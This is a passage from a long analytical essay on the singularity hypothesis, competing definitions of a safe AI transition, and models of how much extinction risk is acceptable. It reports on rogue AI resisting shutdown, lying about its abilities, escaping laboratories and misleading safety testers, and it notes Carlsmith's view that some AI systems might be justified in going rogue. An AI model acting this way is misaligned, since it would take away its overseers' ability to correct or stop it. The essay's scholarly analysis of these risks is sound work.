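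Evidence could move opinion about the weaker claim much sooner.

| Possible finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating over several generations of AI while staff and computing power stay flat | A self-sustaining acceleration, though not yet the thousandfold growth that Thorstad disputes |
| AI does more of the research, but each gain in capability adds less to research productivity | Thorstad on falling returns and bottlenecks |
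| A thousand copies of an AI researcher achieve little more than a hundred | The critics of the Ava comparison |
| An AI system devises a fundamentally new training method without being steered towards it | A faster loop than Klainerman expects |
| AI improves rapidly at AI research but not at most other work | A narrow acceleration, with smaller effects outside AI companies at first |

The first finding would be hard to get, because no company is likely to freeze its staff and computing power for an experiment. Researchers would instead have to separate AI's contribution from everything else statistically, and for that they would again need figures on research inputs.

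### Planning at long odds

Thorstad argues that the urgency of some precautions depends on how likely a singularity is. One of his examples is the windfall clause, an agreement under which an AI company would share its profits if they became enormous. If the singularity hypothesis were true, he says, runaway profits would be among the most important policy issues in the world, and getting companies to sign such clauses would deserve a huge effort. If the hypothesis is improbable, the clauses are still important but less urgent.

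People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen because the premium is small compared with the loss, but they would not spend half their income on insurance. Low odds of a singularity are therefore the strongest argument against measures that are expensive and useful only in an intelligence explosion, such as a standing plan to shut down every large data centre within hours. They are a much weaker argument against measures that would also help in a short burst or a fast but steady transition, such as inspecting AI systems that companies use only internally.

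The best argument against taking expensive measures now is Thorstad's point that people will know more later. But waiting helps only if they learn enough in time to act. Suppose the return estimated by Cunningham and colleagues rose from 9 per cent by two percentage points a year. In three years it would reach 15 per cent, the threshold at which the acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Drafting a law and bringing it into force might take about as long, so a government that began drafting only at the threshold would have no law for about another three years. A government that wanted to wait could require companies to report the relevant figures now, and pass a law in advance that would take effect only if those figures reached a set level.

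## What outcome would count as safe?

Whoever drafts such a law also has to decide what it should prevent. Suppose in 2100 everyone is healthy and rich, but lives under a machine that nobody can remove from power. Some writers on AI risk would call this a safe outcome, and others would call it an existential catastrophe. So two officials could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a plan had worked.

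### Survival

The least demanding standard is that humanity survives. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four things that AI could do to people. It could wipe them out (extinction), shrink the population drastically for thousands of years (near-extinction), become so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices (loss of autonomy), or take political control while leaving people fairly free in their private lives (loss of control). The paper counts only the first three as failures, over a period of a few thousand years. A world governed by machines can therefore meet this standard, as long as people still run their own lives.

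The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build extremely powerful AI | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of merely human-level systems could also be dangerous | Work on lesser harms |
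| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each company and country gains by carrying on | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy people | AI and people compete for resources and control | Improve alignment, and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years | Build better tools for detection and shutdown |

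Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. To estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories.

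The risk estimate also depends on which outcomes count as safe. Suppose alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 20 of those percentage points are futures in which AI rules people kindly. Someone who counts being ruled as a failure would give alignment only a 30 per cent chance. With the same forecasts and the other layers unchanged, the risk rises from 6.25 to 8.75 per cent.

People who disagree about almost everything else can agree on human survival as a standard for safety, and machines needn't be morally perfect to meet it. A superintelligence that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space, would be safe by this standard. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because companies would then build a system that stayed and did useful work.

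A policy that prevents disasters can also make survival less likely. In one example from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident that occurs to build support for a ban. The philosopher Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a mere means of protecting others. In their replies to critics, the three say they never proposed causing accidents. That is true, but they come close to the policy Vredenburgh describes when they suggest in the original paper that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability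 after an accident to licences before release, partly because licences prevent more accidents.

Her more basic complaint is that the standard ignores how well people live. If AI systems took most of the world's resources, people might stay alive and free but in conditions about as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues admit the omission but think such a future is unlikely. They see little reason for lasting misery if humans control AI or live peacefully beside it, and they think an AI that competed with people for resources would have no reason to leave them just enough to survive. This overlooks the possibility that a dictator with obedient machines could keep everyone else poor while humans, strictly speaking, remained in control.

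They do accept a fifth survival story from another critic, Leonard Dung, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. Suppose each system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with all of the resources. If there are many and they bargain, humanity survives with roughly half of the resources, which a cautious person would prefer. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

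### What the surveys ask

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk combine extinction with a loss of power. They come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. One question asked them to divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run results of machines that outperform people at every task. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Another question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant of this question limited the forecast to the next hundred years, and another asked about the same outcome as a result of people's inability to control AI.

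*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the general question. The version about control had a median of 10 per cent. That is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, AI Impacts considered the results consistent because the median was 5 per cent or more for all four questions.

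AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median for the general question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their minds. About a tenth of the researchers invited took part, and the people who ran the survey think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent. The paper on the event attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, and also to changes in wording and the passage of time.

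These figures don't measure the chance of failing a particular standard, because respondents had to decide for themselves whether people with every comfort and no political power had suffered something "similarly permanent and severe". If two researchers were both certain of that future, one could have answered 0 per cent and the other 100 per cent.

### Keeping people in control

Good's condition, that the ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, suggests a stricter standard. By this standard, a transition is safe only if people continue to direct AI systems and can correct them or switch them off. Its advantage is that nobody has to get everything right at the start. If a society discovers after ten years that it gave its machines a bad goal, it can change the goal. The same mistake might be permanent under a ruler that nobody could remove.

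The standard doesn't specify which people should have control, or what they may do with it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. If the AI succeeds, it has done what its makers wanted. People can also lose effective control of an AI that never disobeys them. An official who approves a thousand AI decisions a day without understanding them may still have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

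### The benefits without a takeover

Carlsmith uses a narrower test with two parts, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a scenario in which rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from a laboratory. Carlsmith calls this scenario "loss of control", but he is concerned with how AI gained power, while Cappelen and colleagues use the phrase to discuss whether AI holds political power at all. If people hand over power voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, the outcome still meets Carlsmith's Safety condition, though he adds that it could still be bad.

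The benefits condition requires that some people have access to the main good things a superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, even if they don't use that access. A government that could cure cancer but chose not to would still meet the condition.

In Carlsmith's terms, people fail on the alignment problem if they don't achieve Safety, which they can do in three ways. They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can't safely use their main abilities, perhaps because they trust the agents only with mathematics. They *solve* it if they build the agents and can safely use those abilities. Solving the problem brings the benefits by definition, but avoiding or handling it might bring them too, through narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly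 non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary.

He sets a modest standard because he cares most about what he calls transition benefits, meaning safe superintelligent help with the transition itself. People could use this help to make the next generation of AI safe, improve cooperation between governments and think through difficult ethical questions. They would not need to know beforehand how to control every later system, since their AI assistants would be better able to work that out or warn them that nobody could.

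Someone can therefore solve the problem in this modest sense without making the world safe. Carlsmith admits that one company might solve it when a rival's rogue system had already escaped and was about to take control. A totalitarian state could also solve it and use its superintelligence for repression. A minister who heard that somebody had solved alignment would still need to know who had done it, what they intended to do next and how far behind the others were.

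### Alignment with whose values?

A more ambitious standard is that AI systems should want what people want. In one version, which Carlsmith calls complete alignment, superintelligent systems fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The argument for complete alignment starts from the fear that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence with long-term goals. If the system pursued those goals to the extreme, a small mistake in them could make the whole future worthless, so the goals would have to be exactly right.

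Carlsmith doubts most of this argument. He thinks limits on an AI's options would probably help, rules such as never lying could restrain how it pursued its goals, and people shouldn't give up the ability to correct it. In an earlier version, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he suggests an honest question-answerer would probably be enough. People could ask it what they would want on reflection, instead of building the answer into a machine that acts on it.

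Any version of this standard also has to specify whose values count. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to train AI workers to promote their employer's success, often at a competitor's expense. Two systems could each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still be in conflict. Alignment with humanity as a whole avoids this only if humanity has common values, or at least an accepted way of settling its differences. Even then, people disagree about what makes a value correct. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is very uncertain about metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true) and doesn't want humanity to "bet the universe" on one metaethical theory.

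In a 2010 paper, Chalmers asked how people could bring about a good singularity, and he covered both control and alignment. He distinguished internal constraints on an AI's abilities and values, such as giving it concern for human welfare, from external constraints on its relations with people, such as confining it to a simulated world. Internal constraints are hard to maintain because each generation of AI builds the next, so the values have to survive every redesign. A confined system can still influence people through the information it gives them, but they can't benefit from it without that information.

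Chalmers also thought that people would need a place in the world after the singularity. He considered four options, which were extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which people enhance or upload themselves until they can keep up with the machines. Inferiority worried him even if the machines treated people well, because it might greatly reduce the significance of human lives. Some people would not count integration as survival. Cappelen and colleagues include a merger with AI among their unusual cases, but quote Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as having become extinct, not as having become us. Few of Chalmers's critics took up these questions, and by his count only three of the 26 contributions to the symposium were mainly about how best to negotiate the singularity.

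### Security with the future left open

Ord's standard is *existential security*, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Such a catastrophe need not be extinction, so a permanent tyranny would fail this standard even if it kept everyone alive. Ord and MacAskill have suggested using such security for a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

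In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader aim. A viatopia is an intermediate stage in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one possible form of it. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep many options open. His provisional conditions for a viatopia include material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, a wide choice of futures, and public debate in which the better arguments win over time.

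MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society and with dealing with urgent problems one at a time. He rejects the first because past utopias look dystopian to later generations, and he thinks ours would too. He sees more merit in the second, but it gives no way to choose between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

People who care only about survival could be missing most of what is at stake. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives his calculation that raising the value of the future, if humanity survives, from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as making survival certain. This holds if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, because either change would then raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent.

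The calculation doesn't show that anybody knows how to produce the extra 2.5 points, which MacAskill considers the best argument against his view. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. His list avoids part of this problem, because abundance and peace are useful for almost any future people might aim for, but its items can conflict. He wants to keep many futures possible and to make viatopian institutions hard to overturn. For example, a constitution that permanently protected open debate would rule out every future in which people voted to give it up.

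### Four outcomes

Four cases show how much these standards differ. In the first, a superintelligence governs the world for people's benefit and nobody can remove it, much like Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario. In the second, there is no single ruler, but machines do all the work and make all the important decisions, while people live comfortably without any say. In the third, one company or state owns a superintelligence that always obeys it. In the fourth, a worldwide ban prevents anyone from building a superintelligence.

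| Standard | Benevolent AI ruler | People comfortable but powerless | One owner of an obedient superintelligence | Lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Pass | Pass if people still make meaningful choices in their own lives | Pass unless the owner uses it to destroy or enslave everyone else | Pass while the ban holds |
| Human control | Fail | Fail | Pass, though very few people have the control | Pass |
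| Alignment with human values | Pass if people would endorse its rule on reflection | Partial, since people value self-government as well as comfort | Pass for the owner's values, uncertain for everyone else's | Nothing to align |
| Safety and Benefits | Safety only if people gave it power freely; Benefits doubtful | Safety only if people gave up power freely; Benefits doubtful | Pass on both | Safety, but Benefits only by other means |
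| Existential security with an open future | Fail if nobody can ever change course | Fail if nobody can ever change course | Fail if the owner can make its power permanent | Depends on other risks and on whether people can lift the ban |

The disagreement over the **benevolent ruler** is partly about whether being ruled is bad in itself. Cappelen and colleagues compare being ruled to religious life, since many believers think that serving a god is the best way to live, even if the god acts in bizarre and incomprehensible ways. Carlsmith cares how the ruler got its power. Two worlds could be identical today, but he would count one as a failure because its ruler had seized power and the other as safe from rogue AI because people had appointed it. In either world, people might get the benefits only when the ruler agreed. Even people who would be happy with a kind ruler have a practical reason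 to hesitate, because the surest way to find out whether a ruler is kind is to see what it does with power, and by then nobody can take the power back.

Whether **comfort without power** counts as safe depends on whether one cares only about people's welfare or also about their having a say. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version in which AI keeps humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge, and note that some definitions wouldn't fully count this as survival because it may severely restrict people's autonomy. Carlsmith's definition of Safety allows people to hand over power voluntarily, but he hopes instead that they will keep trying to understand and shape their situation, with AI systems as honest and friendly assistants. He wants human judgement to be as wise and well informed as possible before people hand over more, if they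 ever do.

The **single owner** does well on technical standards and badly on political ones. An engineer who set out to build a system that never disobeys would have succeeded completely, but the system's obedience would let the owner ignore everyone else. Spreading power among several owners might satisfy MacAskill better, but more people could then misuse a superintelligence. Carlsmith allows that the future might sometimes go better if an AI with good values disobeyed a dictator, and anyone who agrees can't treat obedience as the whole of safety.

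Whether a **ban** would be safe depends largely on how long it lasts. In an earlier version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith pointed out that unless people prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built, they must eventually handle the problem or fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider three strengths of ban: on systems stronger than existing ones, on all machine learning, or even on programming languages. The boundary of the first would be fuzzy. None of the past cases in which people learned from accidents has influenced a technology for a thousand years. A government strong enough to enforce a ban for that long might resemble the surveillance state in another of Tegmark's scenarios, which would leave few futures open. A temporary ban would fit MacAskill's view better if people used the time to gain wisdom and security, but it would meet the survival standard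 only if they were ready when it ended.

### Can people achieve safety?

People can't secure thousands of years of survival on a particular day, as they can sign a treaty or solve a technical problem. A *transition risk* is the one-off risk of passing from one condition to another, whereas a *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Cappelen and colleagues argue that overseeing dangerous systems carries a state risk. Each safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or an off switch, and new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has a defence against them. Successful oversight may even encourage developers to build more powerful systems.

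If humanity has a one in a thousand risk of being destroyed every year, the chance that this happens within 3,000 years is about 95 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 60,000. If the risk were instead one in a thousand a year during the first century and halved in each later century, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long humanity lasted. Existential security therefore requires people to keep reducing the risk, or to get it close to zero and hold it there.

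Carlsmith doesn't think this generation should try to guarantee permanent safety, because he feels that would be trying to "grip too hard" and control the future too much. He would rather put later people in a position to get safe superintelligent help with their own decisions. People could achieve that and later lose it. A viatopia would also be a state that people reach and then have to maintain, at least until they know where they want to go.

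Safety is harder to maintain when no single decision seems to endanger it. Vredenburgh compares the accumulative risks described by Kasirzadeh to the years before a financial crisis, when banks gradually cut their reserves and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. Each new AI system might likewise add a large benefit and a tiny risk, so a regulator who judged systems one at a time could approve them all and still end up with a dangerous total risk. She suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to find out how large a shock banks could survive. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a regulator should also account for how each year's development makes the next year's more likely, because society becomes more dependent on AI and finds it harder to turn back.

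These standards all concern what happens to people, but some AI systems might matter morally too. Carlsmith thinks they could well be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If they are, controlling them could mean confining, watching, altering and deleting a vast number of unpaid workers with no rights. He still thinks it is better, in expectation, for people to know how to prevent rogue behaviour, but he accepts that some kinds of control might be unjust and that some AI systems might be justified in going rogue. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes AI rights among the areas where people could work to improve the future. If the interests of AI systems count, an obedient superintelligence could be a moral failure even if its owner shared the benefits with everyone.

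Cappelen and colleagues give a more self-interested reason to treat AI systems well. They suggest that systems with rights might be more willing to live in peace with people. The two reasons sometimes lead to different policies. A company that trained its systems to enjoy serving might have little to fear from them, but that wouldn't settle whether it was right to make them that way.

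## How much risk may a safe transition carry, and who decides?

People who agree on what a safe outcome would be still can't be certain of reaching it. They have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept on the way, and who may accept it on behalf of everyone else.

### What delay buys

Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks in *Superintelligence*, where he called the latter "step risks". EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk. Because a state risk accumulates over time, people have a reason to end it quickly. Building superintelligence poses mainly a transition risk, which generally doesn't grow with the length of the transition, so the distinction alone isn't a reason for or against delay. Delay helps if people use the time to make the transition safer, but it also exposes them for longer to other dangers that could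 destroy them, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

In an invented example, building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, which ten years of safety work would cut to 5 per cent. A successful transition ends the background risk from everything else. Humanity's chance of survival is then 90 per cent if it builds now, or 95 per cent multiplied by the chance of getting through the decade if it waits.

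| Background risk per year | Chance of getting through the decade | Chance of survival if people wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.54% | 94.7% | 90% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 86% |

Waiting is better only if the background risk is below about 0.54 per cent a year. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about delay because one of them sees a greater risk from pandemics.

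The example allows only two dates, although at the break-even point, if safety improved steadily, waiting about five years would be slightly better than either. It also assumes that the safety work gets done, but a badly designed pause might drive development into secret programmes that do less of it. The background risk might rise during the wait, because AI systems powerful enough to help someone design a weapon would already be in use. Finally, the example counts only survival, so it leaves out the people who would die of ordinary diseases in those ten years and the benefit of a better life afterwards.

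Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, generalises the calculation to any date. He finds that people should wait as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful transition by a larger proportion each year than the background risk takes away. If safety work shrinks the transition risk by a steady percentage, the largest risk worth taking is

background risk ÷ (background risk + yearly rate of safety improvement)

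Binder's illustrative figures are a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a transition risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. With these figures, the acceptable transition risk is about 1 per cent. In the invented example, where the transition risk halves every ten years, the acceptable level is about 1.4 per cent at the lower background risk. The transition risk would fall to that level after 28 years, and the overall chance of survival would be 96 per cent.

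Binder also concludes that if the background risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually deploy a superintelligence however dangerous it is, because extinction would otherwise be certain in the end. But if better treaties and vaccines could keep lowering the background risk, people would not be forced to take that risk.

Binder's most worrying result is that a government that fears its own destruction will accept more transition risk than is best for humanity. It does so because it uses a higher background risk than humanity as a whole faces. If it puts that background risk at 1 per cent a year, it will accept a transition risk of about 9 per cent, although waiting until the transition risk fell to 1 per cent would be best for humanity. He warns that publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cuts the transition risk from 15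 to 8 per cent, a government that would have waited now goes ahead. By its own rule it would have gone ahead about five years later anyway, so the technique does harm mainly if other people could have used those years to stop the government or make the system safer.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) reaches a simpler rule, that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. This is a reasonable first guess, but the answer also depends on whether work done during the delay can lower the AI risk. If that risk were 50 per cent and no amount of work could lower it, waiting would only postpone it. McAleese mentions other factors that could change the answer, including war and a stock of unused hardware that might make later progress more abrupt.

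### Jones's dilemma

These calculations treat survival as the only goal. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to show the trade-off.

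To compare growth with death, he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at around $250,000, roughly six times as much. Running the AI for another year carries a 1 per cent risk of death, so the expected loss is about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should keep it running. As they get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

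How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds less than the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk doubles to 2 per cent, the loss from another year, 12 per cent, exceeds the gain, 10 per cent, so they should never switch the AI on, whichever value γ takes.

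Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start, and gives the highest risk worth taking. It also allows for a literal singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and for medical advances that halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
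|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's and death counts as zero. Well-being today is therefore 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. If people would otherwise have stayed at 6, that rise would be worth up to a one-in-seven risk of death. But consumption would have grown by 2 per cent a year anyway, which, with Jones's other assumptions, halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent. When γ is exactly 1, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

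Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much because its value doesn't level off the way the value of consumption does. A tenth car adds little to a life, but another ten healthy years add about as much as the previous ten did. Jones describes the risk that AI kills people and the chance that it keeps them from dying as being "in the same units." A planner who wants to know whether Jones's model supports caution should therefore ask how much AI would improve medicine before asking how much it would raise growth.

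Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. The second result assumes that the choice is now or never. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans within two centuries, or a safer AI could do so in fifty years, nearly all future generations would get the benefit without anyone taking a 91 per cent risk of extinction.

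Jones himself says that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden's *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (2024) extends Jones's model to include such pauses. The code behind Houlden's original table of pauses found only the best of nearby options. He corrected the table in August 2025 and found cases in which some pause is better than none. Precise recommendations from any of these models probably warrant caution, since they may contain similar errors.

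### Bostrom on people alive today

Bostrom's recent work relies even more on longer life. In 2014 he saw less reason to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, which was a big reason he thought fast hardware progress was undesirable. But the notes also record that someone who counts only people now alive has a reason to prefer speed, since advanced technology might save them from dying.

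Bostrom (2026) develops that second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

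(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The assumption about medicine does most of the work. If a successful superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the same arithmetic would allow a risk of only 33 per cent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so models that let the launch date vary are more useful. In these models, waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5 per cent of the present population dies each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. Bostrom's formula can be applied to the invented example, in which safety work halves the risk every ten years, and compared with Binder's.

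| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly risk of waiting | Go ahead once the transition risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, low background risk | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Humanity's survival, high background risk | 1% | 13% |
| Years of life for people now alive, if success gives them 60 years | 2.5% | 9% |
| Years of life for people now alive, if success gives them 1,400 years | 2.5% | 26% |

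All four decision-makers have the same facts about AI safety. If the risk today is 10 per cent, the first would wait almost three decades and the last would launch immediately. If it is 50 per cent, even the last would wait nine or ten years.

Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the danger is soon over, and if it is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls. Long delays make sense mostly when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. He adds refinements, such as valuing distant years less and assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives, and most of them change the best launch date but not the overall pattern.

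Bostrom's practical advice depends on when a delay happens. Before anybody has built a system capable of full superintelligence, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have one, they can study it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability ("swift to harbor") and then pausing before full deployment ("slow to berth"), often for months or a few years.

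The weakness of that plan is that people must contain the finished system while they study it, before they know whether it is safe. A superintelligence that could escape from a laboratory, or mislead the researchers testing it, might start the transition before anyone had chosen to. If containment is unreliable, the danger begins when training ends, and a pause after that comes too late.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. He notes that such tests can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system with a 20 per cent risk would still pass four tests out of five on average. But he argues that a decision-maker who launches if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing will do better than one who fixes a launch date in advance.

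### Whose lives, and whose consent?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, as its full title indicates. In a note at the top of the forum version, he warns that other important factors would affect which date is best all things considered. He set aside an analysis that counts all possible future people, and said it might never get done. The omission matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as cutting short about eight billion present ones. Bostrom's earlier work, which the paper cites, showed that when future people are counted, very long delays could in theory be justified if they made extinction less likely.

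Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position a form of AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, would like to reach 65, and thinks the race towards superintelligence may kill him first. The label is a little unfair, because Bostrom's paper recommends a pause at the most dangerous stage. But the first half of Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor", is easier to follow than the second, which calls for going slowly later. A company can quote the first half today, but whether anyone later slows down will depend on competition, investors and governments.

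Commenters also objected that existing people care about more than their own years of life. On LessWrong's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one listed wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and replied that concern for children favours delay while concern for elderly parents favours speed. He also described his approach as one component of a more plausible view, or one group of members in a "moral parliament". That qualification makes the 97 per cent figure much less alarming, but it also means nobody should use it as a limit on acceptable risk.

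In the models, a small chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of that share of the population. Jones points out that, for an individual, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a disaster that kills 10 per cent of the population both mean a 10 per cent chance of dying, but many people think extinction is worse. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a project certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would be about as good as doing nothing. Almost nobody would agree to that, which suggests that people care about how the benefits and deaths are distributed as well as about the average.

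Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient agrees to the operation, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody. People also differ in how much risk they should accept. In the invented example, where the prize is 1,400 years of life, Bostrom's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 59 per cent for somebody who expects to live another ten years, but only about 19 per cent for somebody who expects another sixty. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. But averaging their interests with those of healthy young people doesn't secure the consent of either group.

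*Democratising Risk* argues that scholars of existential risk should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. It warns that the field could otherwise recommend responses that do more harm than good. The models above illustrate why the assumptions need to be open, because a panel of experts that chose γ, the discount rate and whether to count future people would have decided most of the question before any public debate began.

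A vote would exclude children and future people, and a majority that expects to benefit could impose a fatal risk on a minority that refuses. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto and amount to a permanent ban, which would harm people dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Any workable procedure will therefore expose some people to a risk they rejected.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

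In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

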